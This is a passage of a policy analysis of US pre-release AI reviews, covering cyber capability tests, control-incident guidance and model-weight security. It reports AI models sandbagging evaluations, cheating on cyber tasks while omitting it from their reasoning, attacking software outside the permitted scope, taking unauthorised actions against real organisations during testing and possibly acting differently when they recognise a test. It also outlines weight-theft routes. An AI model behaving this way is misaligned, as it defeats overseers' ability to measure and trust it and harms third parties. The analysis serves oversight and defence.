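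After OpenAI's disclosure, lawmakers pushed for incident reporting and compulsory testing before deployment, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. Incident reporting addresses what happened in July, but compulsory testing would leave the same gap as voluntary testing, because the attack began during a test before deployment.

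The labs were also slow to notice or report what had happened. TechRadar's columnist writes that the false police tip went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm the Gemini breach. If Anthropic had submitted its model to the government on the day after the tip, a 30-day review would have ended on 18 August, about six weeks before the tip came to light, and even a 60-day review would have ended before then. Reviewers who ask a lab for its incident record could therefore get an honest answer that leaves out the most relevant incident.

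### The October practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October guidance on control incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA, is the federal document that comes closest to covering these cases. The Vanguard USA, a news site, reports that CISA said the guidance was aimed particularly at "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages, which work roughly as follows.

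- Prepare. The lab gives agents only the access that their task needs, limits their connections to the outside and builds a way to stop them quickly. Staff hold drills and agree in advance how to grade the severity of an incident.
- Detect. Staff monitor the model, the software around it, the machines and the network, and they test the monitors too, since an agent might interfere with them.
- Respond. The lab shuts down the agents involved, pauses similar ones and keeps the evidence that investigators will need.
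- Recover. Before restarting, staff rebuild from versions they trust and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident.
- Report. The lab tells those affected, notifies the government and shares information with the public where appropriate.

The agencies recommend that labs start or resume a training run, an evaluation or a deployment only when senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. A responsible person would then have to make a decision at the start of a run, months before any release review. But the lab would be judging itself, and The National Law Review notes that one risk assessment can cover several runs, so a lab with many experiments under way could approve a whole batch and still follow the advice. The agencies also recommend that independent auditors examine the controls, which would make the lab's approval more credible.

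Labs must meet any existing legal duties to notify the government, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA also invite labs to send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST's testing centre and the NSA. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Near-misses are useful to collect because they are evidence of weak controls before anyone outside the lab gets hurt. The National Law Review's summary gives no deadline for these voluntary reports. A Senate bill mentioned by The Vanguard USA would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

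TechRadar's columnist objects that the practices are written for labs, when the victims were ordinary organisations that were not training or testing anything. He is right about the scope, since the document advises labs to warn affected parties but gives a hospital or a ministry little help in spotting someone else's agent in its systems. He also complains that the recommended monitoring leaves out accounts and access credentials, which an agent usually uses to act inside another company's software. That technical criticism seems fair, though a security vendor would also want organisations to buy this kind of monitoring.

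NIST plans to revise its general handbook on incident response and may add a second part on harmful actions that no attacker caused, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the workshop behind that plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. If they are right, automatic shutdown matters more than notifying the government, which mostly helps with the next incident.

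The practices are voluntary, but lawyers writing in The National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which would give a lab that ignored them a harder time in court. CNA reports that the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By the same date they are to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", with minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. These controls would apply whether or not a release is near, but they too depend on the companies keeping their word.

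### Internal deployment and reviews at several points

A lab's staff may use a model for weeks or months between testing and release, and no fixed part of the order's review covers that period. The model works on the lab's own code, often with tools and sometimes with fewer filters than customers would face, and it may help build its successor. If it behaves badly, it could damage the systems that hold the lab's weights and safety tests.

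Some bills before Congress would keep the gap. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating it. A lab's own use is therefore not deployment, however extensive. The exclusion is also a little risky at the partner stage, because a lab could describe an early-access programme as evaluation. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act goes further. It would require labs to have frameworks that cover decisions about both internal and external deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

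The FRONTIER Act may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill to widen incident reporting and to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Those duties would directly regulate one important internal use, whether or not a model is released. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so Trahan may not need his support to get the bill through the House.

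The alternative to one review at release is a series of smaller checks, each looking at what can go wrong next:

- Before a run in which the model acts as an agent, someone outside the team checks the test environment and the means of stopping the run.
- Before internal deployment, testers look at whether the model stays within its task, and what it could reach inside the lab if it didn't.
- Before partners get the model, the government carries out the full review that the order describes.
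- After a major update, testers repeat the parts that the update could have changed.

Gottheimer's bill already includes the last of these, since developers would have to give the NSA access again before deploying a model with "substantial modifications". New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that his September announcement covered new versions of the most powerful models. The burden of a repeat review would depend on what counts as substantial. Labs update their products often, and if each update required another 30 days of review, they would have a reason to delay repairs as well as improvements. A repair that closes a security hole should probably go out at once, with the review afterwards.

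The obvious objection to a series of reviews is the time it would take. Four reviews of 30 days would take 120 days, longer than the review period in the draft that the White House abandoned. But the earlier reviews can be shorter, because they concern the lab's controls more than the model's full ability, and what testers learn in one review can shorten the next. Staffing is a bigger problem. On its present budget, the centre at NIST could hardly follow every large training run at several labs. Outside auditors could do some of the work, although Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

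The start of internal deployment is also hard to date. Staff often start using a model gradually while training continues, whereas release to partners is an event with a contract and a list of recipients. A workable trigger for review might be the first time the model runs as an agent with access to the lab's ordinary systems, or the first time people outside the team that built it can use it. A lab can look up both in its own records, but a government would have to trust the lab to report them or have someone inside the lab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed the second option, giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI quickly promised to match it.

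Even a review before internal deployment could have come too late for Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were still being evaluated. Finding out how dangerous a model is requires running it, so the testing itself carries some risk. Before the first test, an outside reviewer can examine only the environment where the lab will run the model and whether anyone is ready to shut it down.

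## What testing before release can show

The tests in the US government's review are secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as assessments of offensive cyber ability, which adds little to the order's phrase "classified benchmarking process". Much more is public about the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023 and publishes many of its results. The NSA's benchmark probably uses similar tests, since labs and private testing firms also use them.

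### From question sets to real software

Testers usually start with cheap, simple tests and move on to expensive, realistic ones.

The cheapest test is a question set. Testers give the model hundreds of questions on topics such as network protocols or common software flaws, and a program scores the answers. A high score is weak evidence of danger, because a model can know how an attack works and still fail to carry one out. If the model answered as well as it could, a low score is somewhat better evidence of safety.

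In a capture-the-flag task, testers set up a computer with a weakness and hide a piece of text, the flag, behind it. The model gets some tools and passes if it uses them to find and return the flag, so scoring is quick and hard to dispute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

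Each of these tasks covers one skill, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. To test that, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, and the attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished it in 3 of 10.

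The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways. It had no defenders, and the model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted route in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

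Even this range was easier than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that a set-up error gave the models a better starting position, that AISI had to turn off a Windows protection, and that there was no security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

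The last stage is expert probing. Specialists point the model at real, well-protected software in an isolated laboratory and judge whether what it finds is new and serious. There is no answer key, so the result depends heavily on the specialists. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra built a complete attack on a web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. On that basis, the company concluded that the model had reached the highest cyber level in its safety policy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the private testing firm Irregular, also found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws, but recorded no successful attack on "fully hardened targets". The two companies probably used different targets or put in different amounts of effort. A government that had relied on Irregular's result alone might have rated the model less dangerous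 than OpenAI did.

### Testing the model and testing the product

All of AISI's range results describe what a model can do with its safeguards off. A capability evaluation has to work this way because testers can't tell whether a model that refuses to attack a network could have succeeded. OpenAI gives this as the reason AISI disabled the cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking requests) on GPT-5.6 Sol in a July evaluation.

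In a safeguard test, testers use the product as customers would get it and try to obtain help that it should refuse. By late 2025, AISI's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The useful result is therefore how much effort an attacker needs. Several hours of expert work would put off a casual criminal but not a foreign intelligence service. The effort needed can also fall quickly. AISI's *Blog* lists a technique from February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems.

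The order's threshold concerns capability, so only a test of the model without its filters can settle whether the order covers it. A test of the product with its filters matters more for deciding how widely a lab can safely offer the model. A good result on one test can't make up for a missing result on the other, because stolen weights run without the filters.

What testers can learn depends heavily on the kind of access the lab gives them, which the order leaves open.

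| Access | What testers can do | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | Check whether refusals and filters hold | What the model could do without them |
| A version with refusals and filters removed | Measure hacking ability | Why the model succeeded or failed |
| Reasoning traces, the working notes a model writes before it acts | Look for cheating or deliberate failure | Anything the model leaves out of its notes |
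| Internals, meaning the weights and the activity inside the model as it runs | Compare that activity with the model's behaviour, or train the model further to bring out hidden skills | A great deal, since methods for reading internals are still immature |

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, says that developers already "frequently" give its testing centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. Gottheimer's bill would also entitle the NSA to information about a model's training, safety tests and deployment plans, MeriTalk reports. Access to a model's internals would be the hardest to get, because testers would have to work inside the lab or hold a copy of the weights, and each extra copy could be stolen.

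To review a model's hacking ability, reviewers seem to need at least a version without safeguards. They should also get its reasoning traces, because of how models behave when tested.

### What ten runs can establish

A model given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, so any measured success rate is an estimate. Suppose the model has a fixed chance *p* of finishing a range on each run. A 95% confidence interval is, loosely, the set of values of *p* that fit the observed result reasonably well.

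For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval goes from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 it goes from about 26% to 88%, so the two overlap a lot. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, gives a 37% probability of a gap at least this large between two equally good models. So the runs on The Last Ones don't show that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was better than the older one, or better than GPT-5.5. AISI had some other evidence about the checkpoints, since the newer one also finished a second range that the older one had failed to solve. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 runs of each model.

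On Sacks's reading of the order, only a "step-change" like Mythos would need review. But GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how sceptics have used similar scores like these to argue that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Whether or not the sceptics are right, officials could not have used these tests to determine that one model was a step-change and the other was not.

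Failures are even harder to interpret than differences. If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of failing ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten straight failures therefore can't rule out a success rate of about one in four at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who ran a model with that success rate ten times would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once.

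| Claim about the true success rate (95% confidence) | Runs needed, all failures |
|---|---|
| Below 26% | 10 |
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

Testers can support a claim that the success rate is below a given level if they see no successes in enough runs. The number of runs needed is roughly 3 divided by that rate. If one run succeeds, they need more runs to support the same claim.

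Even a 1% success rate might be too high, because an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would get fewer attempts if the target's staff noticed the early failures, which is one reason test ranges need defenders.

A review meant to reassure people needs hundreds of runs to support a claim of safety, but it can confirm in an afternoon that a model is dangerous. One genuine success proves that the model can do a dangerous task under the conditions tested, and 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%.

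Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $50,000, perhaps somewhat more because failed runs tend to use their whole budget. Testers could run many of them at once and finish well within the order's 30 days.

Reviewers need a wider variety of tests. A thousand runs on Zero Energy would give a precise success rate for that range, but it is a small network with no cloud services or real users, so the result would reveal much less about how a model would perform against a hospital's network. AISI concedes that its estimates for long tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could no longer use them to measure how much better the next model was. A good range takes months to build, so reviewers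 need a stock of unused ones before a lab contacts them. Judging by Zero Energy, they will have to replace these ranges faster than they expect.

### When testers get too little out of a model

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. If they do it badly, a capable model can look harmless.

Tests before release can understate what a model can do, partly because they limit its computing time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its standard suite so that it can compare them over the years, and it says this understates their abilities. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six long tasks under that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. On the cyber ranges, where the limit was 100 million tokens, performance was still rising when the tokens ran out, so an attacker who used more might get further than the tests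 showed.

Another part is the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages what it remembers. AISI says the simple harness in its standard suite also lowers success rates. Suppose a model scored 60% on a security test with a plain harness and 90% with one that managed its memory better. If the threshold were 80%, the tester's choice of harness would determine whether the model was covered. Memory probably matters a lot in hacking, where a single run can last more than a day.

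Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so a measured ability is a lower bound. After the Zero Energy test, AISI wrote that the Astra models' abilities "likely exceed" what it had reported. A verdict of "safe" therefore covers only attackers with no better tools, budget or patience than the testers had. It also doesn't cover skilled people working with the model. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, although that may be the more common threat in the near future.

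Reviewers can reduce the risk that tests understate a model's abilities by asking the lab for its best harness and any tricks its staff have found, increasing the computing power until the results stop improving, and setting the threshold some way below the level that worries them. A lab knows its model better than anyone, but it has a commercial reason not to share whatever makes the model look most dangerous, so reviewers would also want to try some tools of their own.

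### Models that recognise a test

The methods described so far rely on the assumptions that the model is trying to do well and that it behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Both assumptions have become doubtful.

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI rightly stressed that these findings came largely from tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors, and nobody has shown that Astra sandbags unprompted. But the result still weakens any verdict of "safe" that rests on low scores, because testers might not notice if a model did start to underperform.

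Reading a model's reasoning traces helps, but less than it used to. OpenAI concluded from its work on Astra that auditors need techniques beyond this. AISI found in July that every model it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks tried to cheat by taking a shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. Models often left the shortcut out of their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked.

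Cheating tends to raise a model's score, which makes the model look more capable than it is. Testers can correct for this by reading the full record of each run, but that is slow when one run on Zero Energy uses 73 million tokens, and it probably costs more than the computing. Cheating also gives reviewers a reason to worry about whether the model will keep to its limits once customers have it.

AISI measured that tendency directly in September. It gave GPT-6 Astra a fully simulated security task, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, and recorded whether the model attacked software outside the permitted scope. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rates for Sol and Astra would be consistent with 3 and 14 attacks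 in 48 runs each. If so, the probability of so large a gap between two models with the same underlying attack rate would be under 1%, and this comparison would be much stronger evidence of a difference than the one on The Last Ones.

According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs that its environment was simulated and acted differently as a result. The effect is hard to predict, because a model might attack more readily if it treats the targets as fake, or less readily if it treats the task as a test of its conduct.

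OpenAI's own testing suggests the opposite. Its system card, the document a lab publishes about a new model, reports that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, though OpenAI lists awareness of being tested as a limitation. Both sets of results could be correct. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, so a model could behave better on average and still be worse in the unusual situations that AISI built. Socket, a security company, complains in its blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the outside findings, although the system card described some.

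A "safe" result from this kind of test can only mean that testers saw no misbehaviour in the situations they tried. AISI based its September evaluation partly on what it knew of earlier incidents, and it calls detecting new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

Making tests more realistic can also make them dangerous. In July AISI gave agents live internet access in a capture-the-flag exercise, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

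AISI has since tightened the security of its testing, and it ran Zero Energy without internet access. That is surely right, but a model can more easily recognise a test when the network is sealed. The incident also means a government reviewer needs the kind of containment and shutdown controls that the October guidance recommends for labs. The public text of the order does not require them.

### The centre at NIST

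The closest US counterpart to AISI is CAISSI, NIST's testing centre. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. This mandate is broader than the order's cyber threshold. The centre also looks for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models.

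The centre works through voluntary agreements. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that labs had not released. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow work in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

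The government had a working system of pre-release tests before the June order, and it already included the most important labs. The centre also has a role in the administration's new framework, according to a Reuters summary of a report in The Information, carried by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. How the centre and the NSA divide the work is not public. A sensible division would have the centre run the broad, unclassified tests and the NSA add those that depend on classified information.

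The centre's capacity is a weak point. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. None was hiring at the end of September. The centre also lost two directors in 2026. The first left within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST has been filling in as director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

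The centre has also published little about the models that Americans use most. It tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model jointly with AISI in late 2024, and both governments wrote up the tests. Its most prominent public model assessments from 2025 and 2026 are of Chinese systems: several DeepSeek models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3. It has also published research on agents, including an article about models that cheat on evaluations.

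On 26 June, Senator Budd wrote about reports of an order to stop publishing, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 still came out in July. It found that the model trailed leading American models at hacking. If there was such an order, it either had exceptions or took time to take effect. Outsiders can check almost none of the 40 or more evaluations, so they cannot tell how many runs the evaluations used or how hard the testers tried.

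### Government and private testers

Gottheimer, whose bill would give the reviews to the NSA, says that private testers lack the clearances and the capacity. He has a point about clearances. A private firm can't run a classified benchmark without cleared staff and secure premises, and only the government knows which undisclosed flaws and foreign operations the test should take into account. But money and paperwork can solve this problem. American defence contractors have employed cleared staff for decades, and the government could clear a few testing firms the same way. Clearing them would take time, which is a reason to start before a law requires the reviews.

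His claim about capacity is harder to accept. No private tester has shown that it could examine every frontier model in a month, and neither has the government. Its civilian centre is small and isn't recruiting, and the NSA doesn't disclose how many people it has for this work. AISI is much better funded, but it still turned to an American company, SpecterOps, for help building Zero Energy. It also worked with Irregular on the research showing that testers need large token budgets.

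Private testers also depend on labs for access to unreleased models, and a firm that publishes harsh findings might not get the next one, a weakness Gottheimer could have stressed more. Government testers have a different conflict of interest, because the administration that would judge the models also wants American labs to stay ahead, and the NSA has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into foreign networks. The centre's move towards the White House makes this more worrying.

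The reasons for using both government and private testers are mostly practical. OpenAI and Irregular disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra could beat hardened targets, and OpenAI and AISI got opposite results on whether it stays within its limits better than its predecessor. A review with only one tester would have missed both disagreements. Several testers can also try different tools, which is the best available protection against tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. The government could run the secret tests and make the final judgement itself, and pay cleared firms to do the hundreds of repeat runs that a claim of safety needs.

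## Protecting model weights from theft and misuse

If a lab finds a dangerous weakness in a model on its own servers, it can tighten a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model. It cannot do any of this to a stolen copy, which runs without the lab's filters and account checks.

Anthropic's public model, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights as the invitation-only Claude Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of that report on the security blog rud.is. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore also have the restricted model.

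Running a stolen model also costs far less than training one. RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the computing cost of using such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. A model with a terabyte of weights fits in the memory of one or two eight-chip servers. At $2.50 an hour per chip, a thief could rent two such servers for $40 an hour.

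### Who might take them

RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 ways to steal a model, and attackers have already used most of them against other targets. The methods include guessing passwords, bribing staff, planting a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device, and breaking in with weapons. Blocking one method does little to stop the others, so even at a lab with excellent software security, an employee can still copy the weights to a disk and steal them.

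Criminals would probably want a model they could use for hacking and fraud without being monitored, or something to hold for ransom. Insiders, who already have access that outsiders would need to gain, include the lab's staff, its contractors and, where the lab rents its computing, some of the data centre's staff. A foreign government can do everything these groups can, and it also knows of undisclosed software flaws, can spend years on an operation and can place agents inside a company. RAND points out that states reuse their tools, so one more theft may require few additional resources.

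RAND counts one clear public case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both companies had already shared the weights with selected outsiders. These cases are a poor guide to what states do. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public.

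A thief can also gain use of a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors could use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the contractors had copied the weights.

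### What the order covers

The June order's conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk cover only the access a lab gives the government, not the lab's own copies of its models. A law firm writing on Mondaq reads the clause the same way, as protection for participating developers. It says the implementation process would settle the details, including safeguards for weights.

Officials have access to a covered model for at most 30 days, but the lab holds the weights for months before that and usually for years afterwards, on many more machines. A lab could meet every expectation in the order while keeping its weights on a badly protected network.

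Labs have commercial reasons to guard their most valuable property. But a stolen model that is good at hacking would also harm hospitals, banks and others who have no say in the lab's security budget. A lab that considers only its own losses will therefore probably spend too little on security. RAND also argues that one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threat could have consequences far beyond its own company.

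In a voluntary review, labs could be asked to show how they protect a covered model's weights. This would have to happen early, because someone can steal the weights of a partly trained model. A check in the last 30 days before release would miss most of the period of risk.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a system at that level could probably stop.

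| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encryption in storage and transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled staff | Dedicated machines for weights, approval by several people, a programme to detect insiders |
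| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, but they differ in how high a priority the state gives to stealing the model. By RAND's definition, SL4 should stop the kind of operation that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 should stop the kind they reserve for a handful of targets.

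The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's best operation. A government that required the measures on RAND's lists would therefore have strong expert support for SL2 and much weaker support for SL4. RAND warns against treating the lists as a compliance standard. A company can complete every item and still leave a forgotten copy of the weights on an old server.

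In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for reaching it. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Contributors, who don't necessarily endorse the text, include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind.

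The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It proposes a network with no outside connection, where the lab develops models and uses them internally. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", each within a single building, that run only software the lab has tested and signed. Each enclave's connection has a physical limit on how much data can leave, and staff carry anything beyond that limit out on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

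A model with millions of online customers can't run on a network with no outside connection. The draft's full design therefore fits internal work much better than public products, and the most popular models are currently the hardest to protect. RAND made an exception for production use because it requires outside connections, and called for research on serving models at SL5.

Lisa Thiergart, the draft's first listed author, estimated in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that most labs are just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4. This is an informed guess, since labs don't publish their levels. If she is right, a typical lab can stop opportunistic hackers but would struggle against a leading state.

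### The main controls

The simplest control is to give fewer people access to the weights. Suppose each person with access has a one in a thousand chance of stealing them in a given year, perhaps after a bribe or a threat. The chance of at least one theft that year is 2% with 20 people and 63% with 1,000. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a limit in the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. A narrow software interface eases this conflict by letting researchers query or fine-tune a model without being able to copy it.

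Two-person approval prevents anyone from moving or opening the weights alone. This stops a lone disgruntled employee or an outsider who has stolen one employee's login. It fails if the second person approves requests out of habit, or if an attacker takes over the system that enforces the rule.

Labs also harden their computers with "allowlisting", which lets a computer run only programs on an approved list. Malicious software that gets onto the computer then won't start. This slows researchers down, since they can't install new tools whenever they want.

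A lab can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip ordinarily needs them unencrypted to run the model, and someone who controls the machine may be able to read them then. "Confidential computing" is meant to protect the weights during use. The processor keeps them encrypted everywhere except inside a protected area, and proves which software it is running before it gets the key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in 2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues still find it incomplete. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial designs aren't built to resist physical tampering with the chip. An attacker might also leak data by combining permitted operations that are each safe alone.

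For the people who remain, the SL5 draft sets out five tiers of vetting, from basic checks up to interviews with the employee and with referees. Anyone who enters the most sensitive areas without an escort needs the top tier and must be with another person. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can match a government's background checks, and they leave open whether labs will need official help. Seniority complicates vetting because an executive can often overrule the staff who enforce the rules. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4 as the level.

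Finally, a lab can hire outsiders to attack its systems. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite, well-funded external team with access to the system's design and code and permission to act as a corrupt employee. At SL4, testers try to get the weights out. These penetration tests are better evidence than a list of controls because they show whether the controls work together. As with capability tests, though, a failed attack shows only that this team didn't get in with the time and tools it had.

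### Slowing the copy

Frontier models are large, so a lab can slow the theft of their weights by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. For example, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. With a limit of 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second, copying the weights would take 840,000 seconds, or just under 10 days. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about 97 days.

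The lab gains time to notice the theft. The table gives the chance that staff catch the thief before the copy is complete, assuming a 1% or 10% chance of noticing each day.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the model | Caught, at 1% a day | Caught, at 10% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits a second | 2 hours 20 minutes | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 megabits a second | 23 hours | 1% | 10% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.7 days | 9% | 64% |
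| 1 megabit a second | 97 days | 62% | More than 99.9% |

A tight limit or good monitoring gives little protection alone, but the two together give much more. The right-hand column is probably too optimistic for theft by a state, because RAND notes that most advanced attackers remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. If discovery takes a year on average, even the 1-megabit limit gives only about a 23% chance of catching the thief in time.

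A thief can get around a limit on network traffic by shrinking the file first. Storing each parameter in half a byte, for example, halves the copying time and makes the model only slightly worse. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

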